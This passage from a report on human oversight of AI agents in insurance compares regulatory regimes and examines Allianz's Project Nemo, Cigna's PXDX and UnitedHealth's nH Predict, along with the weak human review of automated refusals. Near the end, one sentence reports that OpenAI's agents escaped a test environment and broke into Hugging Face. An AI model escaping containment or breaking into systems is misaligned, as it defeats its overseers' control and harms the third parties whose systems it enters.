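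| GDPR and UK data law | Someone with real influence on the decision | Before it, or afterwards if the customer asks | Change the decision | Firm must be able to show that it complies |
| EIOPA Opinion | Board, control functions and trained staff | Throughout the system's life | Left largely to the insurer | Records for the supervisor |
| NAIC bulletin | Senior managers who answer to the board | Throughout the system's life | Left largely to the insurer | Written programme and supporting documents |
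| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent professional | Before a medical refusal, delay or change | Makes the decision | Inspection and periodic review of the software |
| FCA | Senior managers and trained overseers | From design onwards, including in real time | Escalate and challenge | Evidence of customers' outcomes |
| Singapore, voluntary | People with assigned responsibilities | At checkpoints and through monitoring | Approve or reject an action | Audits of whether oversight works |

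The requirements for proof, in the table's last column, are the weakest. No regime in the table sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires a firm to measure that share by planting errors. Most of the required proof is documents about how oversight should work. The FCA's interest in outcomes goes further, because an insurer that has to show fair results will have to look at refused claims. However, accurate agents could produce good average results even if the overseers catch few errors.

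### One refusal under each regime

Several agents refused the kitchen-floor claim, and a handler confirmed the refusal in 30 seconds without seeing the decisive message. Article 14 wouldn't help the customer even after December 2027, because the agents were handling a home claim. The insurer could adopt the same standards voluntarily, but the customer couldn't rely on them as a legal duty.

Under the GDPR, the customer has a good argument that the refusal was solely automated. The handler had formal authority but didn't consider all the relevant data and drew strongly on the coverage agent's draft. The insurer could reply that the handler was free to open the message, and might also dispute that losing 450 euros is significant enough. But a refusal decides whether the customer has a contractual right to the money, so it probably has a legal effect. If the customer succeeds, the insurer must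 justify the automation under one of the exceptions. If it relies on the contract, it must also let her contest the refusal before a person who can change it.

The UK's test would probably lead to the same result, since it is hard to call a confirmation meaningful when the person giving it doesn't know the fact that decides the claim. A British customer could also rely on the FCA's insurance rules, which already require insurers to handle claims fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. This would be simpler because she wouldn't have to show how much of the work the agents did. Many US states similarly prohibit insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation, and the NAIC bulletin reminds insurers that this applies when they use AI.

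EIOPA's Opinion and the NAIC bulletin would give a supervisor grounds to question the insurer about its summaries, workloads and records, but they wouldn't get this customer her money. Singapore's framework would probably require a checkpoint before the letter was sent, since a refusal is a high-stakes action. But the insurer already had a kind of checkpoint, because handlers had to confirm refusals. The framework would help only if the insurer also audited that checkpoint and discovered that handlers were confirming refusals without reading the messages.

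SB 1120 would not apply to the kitchen-floor claim. If the claim had been for medical treatment in California, the law would have required a physician to consider the patient's history, and a 30-second look at a summary would almost certainly have violated it. This is the clearest result under any of the regimes discussed here, but someone would still have to discover the violation. Patients have gone to court over automated health-insurance denials partly for this reason.

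### Should the duty attach to each decision?

Laws that require a person to make each decision assume there is a moment when someone decides. In the kitchen-floor claim, the refusal became likely when the intake agent dropped a date, and everything after that followed fairly mechanically. A duty that applies only to the final confirmation leaves the insurer free to neglect the step that caused the error. It also leads insurers to add approval buttons, which is Green's objection to oversight mandates. A handler who sees one claim at a time is also unlikely to notice that the same fault has affected two hundred others.

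AI agents also change more often than rules about single decisions allow for. The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* concludes from the review that approval at launch followed by periodic reviews will no longer be enough. The FCA has said that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. On this view, the law should focus on the whole system: what the agents may do, how the firm detects faults and who can stop them.

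However, a well-governed system can still wrongly refuse a customer's claim. If an insurer refuses 600 claims a month and 1% of the refusals are wrong, its supervisor may be satisfied, but six households a month don't get the money they are owed. System-wide duties give those households no obvious way to have their cases corrected. They can't see the insurer's error rates, and few people appeal. A duty to decide each refusal properly protects people who never complain, and it gives those who do complain a named person and a stated reason they can challenge. The SCHUFA judgment rests on a similar concern, that a decision could be split up so that no one has to answer for it.

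The case against per-decision duties is strongest when they apply to every step an agent takes. If an agent takes 40 steps per claim and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, an insurer with 10,000 claims a month would need about 3,333 hours of review a month. Having a person decide 600 refusals from the original documents, at ten minutes each, would take 100 hours. A duty that covers only decisions against the customer is therefore practical, and a legislature can specify the evidence a person must consider, as SB 1120 does.

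The insurer would still need system-wide duties covering the summaries, permissions and updates that come before the refusal, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes with the file won't find out why the intake agent keeps losing dates. Supervisors could also require random audits of confirmed refusals and ask insurers to report how many were wrong. This would directly measure the wrongful refusals that reach customers, which a signature or a written policy can't do.

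## What have insurers done, and with what results?

Insurers rarely publish how many of their refusals are wrong. Outsiders learn about real deployments mostly from the companies' own accounts, journalists and court filings. The companies' most favourable figures are about speed, and nobody independent seems to have checked them.

### A person approves each payment

Storms in Australia often cut the power for long enough to spoil the food in people's refrigerators, and standard home contents insurance usually covers the loss. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a multi-agent system that has worked on these claims since July 2025. In the company's example, a customer called Laura loses food worth 250 Australian dollars in a 20-hour power cut and claims online. Seven agents then take part:

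- The planner starts the work and later receives the proposed amount.
- The cyber agent watches over data security.
- The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers spoiled food.
- The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim.
- The fraud agent checks for signs of fraud.
- The payout agent works out how much to pay.
- The audit agent reviews the process and summarises all the agents' decisions for a claims professional.

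The claims professional does this final review less than five minutes after Laura submits her claim, and decides on the payment. Allianz says that "payout decisions are never automated". The company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that the agents escalate potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, and that staff receive training in how to challenge the AI's recommendations.

Nemo's weak point is the audit agent's summary. A professional who reads only the summary won't see any fact that an earlier agent left out, which is the same fault as in the kitchen-floor refusal. Allianz doesn't say whether its staff also open the original claim, or how long they spend on it.

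Allianz reports that processing time for claims under 500 dollars fell from about seven days to less than one. In its other account, Allianz says that claims used to take four days or more and that the time fell by 80%. An 80% cut from seven days would leave 1.4 days, so these figures probably describe different periods or ways of measuring. Thomas Baach, a managing director at Allianz Technology, explains that after a disaster, simple claims used to wait while staff dealt with more complex ones, so much of the gain may have come from ending that wait. A small team handling only food spoilage claims might have achieved part of it.

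Requiring a person to approve every payment is more cautious than the asymmetric rule, which lets agents pay without approval. Suppose 2% of proposed payments on $250 claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of them. Each review then saves an average of $3.50 under the escalation formula, which pays for about five minutes of work at $40 an hour. Allianz defends the review on grounds of trust and fairness, which the formula leaves out. But it is also exploring the same design for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage, and as volumes grow it will have a stronger financial reason to drop the review.

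### Half of the pet claims without a person

Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and customers with simple claims got their money within a few hours. Software reads the vet's invoice, and AI models check details such as the date and policy number against the company's records. The system passes uncertain cases to a person.

Allianz doesn't say who decides refusals in Germany. Its emphasis on fast payouts suggests that most automated decisions favour the customer, and if all of them do, Allianz follows the asymmetric rule. But under the rule Allianz describes, a claim goes to a person when the system is uncertain, regardless of whether the answer is yes or no. If the software confidently misreads an invoice date as falling before the policy began, the rule wouldn't send the refusal to a person. Customers can always contact a person, but they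 have to notice the mistake first.

Allianz calls both systems "human-in-the-loop", which it defines in its general principle as having designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene or correct it. People in that role are on the loop at most, and that description fits the German system much better than Nemo.

### Fraud alerts and underwriting

Some insurers use AI to find things their staff overlooked. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), uses a system called ClaimsGenAI, which produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year and found hundreds of possible recoveries that human adjusters had missed, according to PYMNTS. A recovery is money the insurer can get back from someone else. For example, if a faulty hose caused a kitchen leak, the insurer might pay the customer and then claim from the manufacturer.

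These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many of the 1,000 alerts were right. If 900 were, the system is impressive, but if only 100 were, it has cast suspicion on a lot of honest claims. The recoveries are better evidence that the software adds something, since people had missed them. But a fair comparison would also count what the adjusters found and the software didn't.

Insurers vary widely in how they use AI in underwriting, the process of deciding whom to cover and at what price. Risk & Insurance's *Commercial Insurance Embraces AI While Preserving Human Oversight* reports the broker Lockton's classification. At one end, insurers issue binding quotes in seconds for ordinary car and home policies. In the middle, AI reads documents and scores risks so that underwriters can concentrate on exceptions. At the other end, AI flags anomalies and suggests prices, and people make the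 final decision.

Justin Camara, the new head of US business at the specialist insurance group CFC, believes AI should inform underwriting decisions but not make them, according to Sellers (2026). Sellers reports no results from applying this principle. S&P Global (2026) found that the most persuasive examples at an industry conference in London helped underwriters organise information rather than replacing them. Companies choose what to present at conferences, so this is weak evidence of what they do in practice.

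Underwriting errors are also slow to appear. A customer who gets too high a quote may buy elsewhere, and the insurer never learns that the quote was wrong. If the quote is too low, the insurer may need years of claims to find out.

### 1.2 seconds per refusal

The US health insurer Cigna has used a system called PXDX for more than a decade, so it predates today's AI agents. PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular conditions. Drawing on internal records and interviews with former employees, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that a computer flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

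At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 156 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and inefficient.

The history of the list illustrates the escalation formula. Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them because a review cost more than the claim, and this harmed no patient. PXDX then made refusing almost as cheap as paying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered. It expected to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal.

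Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for a 350-dollar blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna had decided that the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The case shows that a second reviewer at the same company may be no better than the first, but it is a single case picked by journalists, so it can't show how common such mistakes were.

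Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX is meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. In a statement to broadcasters, which OPB published, Cigna added that the process gives its doctors more time for complex cases and that patients who use in-network providers should not face extra costs if a claim is refused.

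The claim about speed is plausible, since the same list can be used to pay matching claims quickly and refuse the others. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PXDX approves, and 300,000 refusals would be less alarming if it had also approved 30 million claims. But neither point explains what the doctors' signatures added. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures, and if the 1.2-second figure is right, those doctors were nominal overseers by any of the definitions discussed earlier.

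Patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). That request doesn't settle whether Cigna broke the law.

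### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict involves much larger sums. Older patients often need weeks in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital, and traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long the stay will last, among other things.

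Patients and their families sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care and, according to Georgetown Law's summary, ignored the judgment of the patients' own providers. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by an industry critic in HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to internal documents the article describes, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target could be disciplined.

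If that description of the target is accurate, it is probably the most damaging detail. An employee who is allowed to depart from a prediction but risks discipline for doing so has no real choice, much like the advisers in Poland whose managers discouraged overrides.

UnitedHealth Group sets out its defence in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians who receive eight to twelve weeks of training. The directors review each patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and, according to the company, do not rely on nH Predict. The company describes the tool as a way to plan a patient's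 discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

On this account, UnitedHealth follows a version of the asymmetric rule. However, the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set when they review whether a patient still needs care. If the tool predicts 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a doctor may then have to decide whether to end coverage. With a longer prediction, that question might not have come up until day 30. Even if the doctor never saw the prediction, the software would have influenced which patients faced a refusal and when. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. Without figures on how closely the dates followed the predictions, an outsider can't tell how much this matters.

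In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed (The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025)). The court has not yet decided whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

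The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff involved, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to disclose the source code or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted the two together, the increase could come from naviHealth's staff and procedures as much as from the software.

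In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs make the unusual argument that customers overpaid for their policies, because the price included a review process that UnitedHealth replaced with nH Predict. If a court accepts this, a promise of human review would have a market value. An insurer that reduced that review to a formality without telling customers would owe them the part of the price that covered it, perhaps even if it had paid their claims. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it is too late to do so.

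### What appeals can show

Social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, this figure is the share of contested refusals that were later reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients contested one. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, then the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between:

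*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The lower figure would be correct if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and the upper figure if all of them were wrong, provided in both cases that the appeals were decided correctly.

| Refusals | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
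| Requests for treatment in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | About 20% | About 80% | 16% | 96% |
| Admission to skilled nursing, 19 insurers | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The first row is consistent with almost any error rate. The Cigna figures come from a 2023 letter, described by ProPublica, from the chair of a congressional committee. They concern requests for approval before treatment, not PXDX.

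The figures in the last row are the most reliable because they come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests from June 2024. A denial can be reversed because of documents that the first reviewer never had, so the share of careless decisions could be below 17%. HHS OIG still concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care.

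naviHealth handled half of these requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals. This is poor evidence against nH Predict, because the requests were about admission. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for such requests in May 2023, and that its doctors never relied on it to refuse them.

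But if that is true, doctors made those refusals without the software, and insurers still reversed 97% of the ones that patients contested. Restricting refusals to doctors evidently doesn't guarantee a sound first decision. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, but it is hard to explain such a high reversal rate by that alone.

### Stakes, direction and time

A company could truthfully say of three of these four systems that a person makes the refusal.

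| System | Who can approve | Who can refuse | Usual sum | Person's time per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nemo | Claims professional | Experienced handler | Up to 500 Australian dollars | Not published |
| German pet insurance | Software, for many claims | Not stated | Not published | Not published |
| PXDX | Software | Doctor, reportedly in batches | A few hundred US dollars | 1.2 seconds, reportedly |
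| nH Predict | Care coordinator | Doctor, though the plaintiffs dispute this | About 16,000 US dollars a stay | Not published |

Nemo and PXDX both deal with claims of a few hundred dollars, but only Nemo looks harmless. The main difference is who loses when the human reviewer misses an error. If Nemo's agents wrongly propose a payment, Allianz loses some money and will want to find out why. When PXDX wrongly flags a blood test, the patient gets the bill and Cigna saves a little money. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to correct wrongful payments but very little reason to look for wrongful denials.

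Speed also means something different for refusals than for payments. Allianz advertises a wait of less than a day, which its customers presumably like because most of them are waiting for money. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per refusal suggests that nobody looked at the claims. A single average processing time hides this difference, so insurers should separately report the time people spend on refusals.

If a typical PXDX claim is worth 500 dollars, the stakes with nH Predict are about thirty times higher. By the escalation formula, if ten minutes of review is justified for the PXDX claim, about five hours would be justified for the nH Predict claim at the same error rate. A patient in a nursing facility also can't wait seven months for an independent reviewer, because someone has to pay for the stay in the meantime.

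None of these companies has published an error rate, an override rate or the outcome of appeals against its system's refusals, and no independent body appears to have tested any of the systems. HHS OIG examined insurers' decisions, but not the tools behind them. Allianz could probably publish the most with the least effort, because its managers already have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the outcomes of claims in Australia. But if handlers accept every recommendation, the outputs and outcomes will match even when both are wrong, so Allianz would also need to audit a random sample of refused claims.

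### Insuring other companies' agents

Insurers also sell cover to businesses whose own AI agents may cause losses, so those businesses' oversight affects insurers' profits. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, though insurers may still have to pay under them when AI causes a loss. Insurers call this "silent" cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report in which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent and therefore largely unpriced. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and some people in the industry call such warnings a campaign to sell new products.

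Many insurers have excluded AI from their cover. Since January 2026, the standard US general-liability form has allowed them to exclude losses from generative AI, and most large insurers have adopted that wording or something broader, according to Artzt and deVadoss in *Agentic AI and the law*. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that exclusions are less common in cyber insurance. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warns that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a financial interest in cover being available, but his concern is reasonable because ordinary software increasingly contains some AI, and a business may not know which losses it can still insure.

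Other insurers offer cover but ask about oversight first. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that they are starting to distinguish supervised AI from systems that run with little or no human intervention. It suggests that an insurer should ask whether a named person is responsible for each system's instructions, which controls keep agents away from data outside their task, and whether the company has written down what its agents must never do. A company with poor answers may face exclusions, narrower cover or a much higher premium. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), the specialist insurer Armilla also tests a customer's models for weaknesses before it commits to cover, and it avoids insuring some uses, such as medical diagnosis.

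The insurer could write these answers into the policy. For example, if a retailer wants insurance against its purchasing agent ordering too much stock, the insurer might cover orders of up to 5,000 euros that the agent places alone, and larger ones only if the logs show that a named employee approved them. It might also require the retailer to keep the logs for two years and report any month in which the agent's spending doubles.

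As with other approval steps, the log records that someone clicked, but not whether they read the order. Suppose the agent's errors would cost 100,000 euros a year with no approval step. If the insurer assumes that employees catch 70% of them, it will base the premium on 30,000 euros of losses. If employees catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the insurer will pay out 86,400 euros. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask how many planted errors a company's employees catch, and could offer a lower premium to companies that can show a high catch rate.

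Oversight records also matter after a loss. When a company's agent harms someone else, the company's professional liability policy will generally pay only if the company itself is alleged to have committed a wrongful act, as Stewarts explains, so someone has to establish what the company did or failed to do. If no person made a mistake, it may be unclear whether the policy covers the loss. This question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A complete log would help establish whether the cause was a missing limit, an ignored alert or something nobody could have foreseen. It could also provide the evidence that makes the company liable, which gives some businesses a reason to record less than they should.

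Approval conditions may become less useful as agents do more business on their own. In November 2026, Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to underwrite and price risks differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape 2026, in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Lockton advises companies that buy insurance, so it has a stake in how insurers respond. But its warning is consistent with experimental findings on people who approve long series of requests, and Mondaq observes that agents can change course faster than people can step in.

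Suppose the retailer's agent can place 200 orders of 500 euros in fifteen minutes, and the manager reads her alerts every thirty minutes. Each order is below the approval threshold, so the agent could spend 100,000 euros before she noticed a problem. An automatic limit of 20,000 euros an hour would reduce that to a fifth. An insurer that takes Lockton's warning seriously should lower the premium for the limit, but give credit for the manager's oversight only on orders that are held until she has read them.
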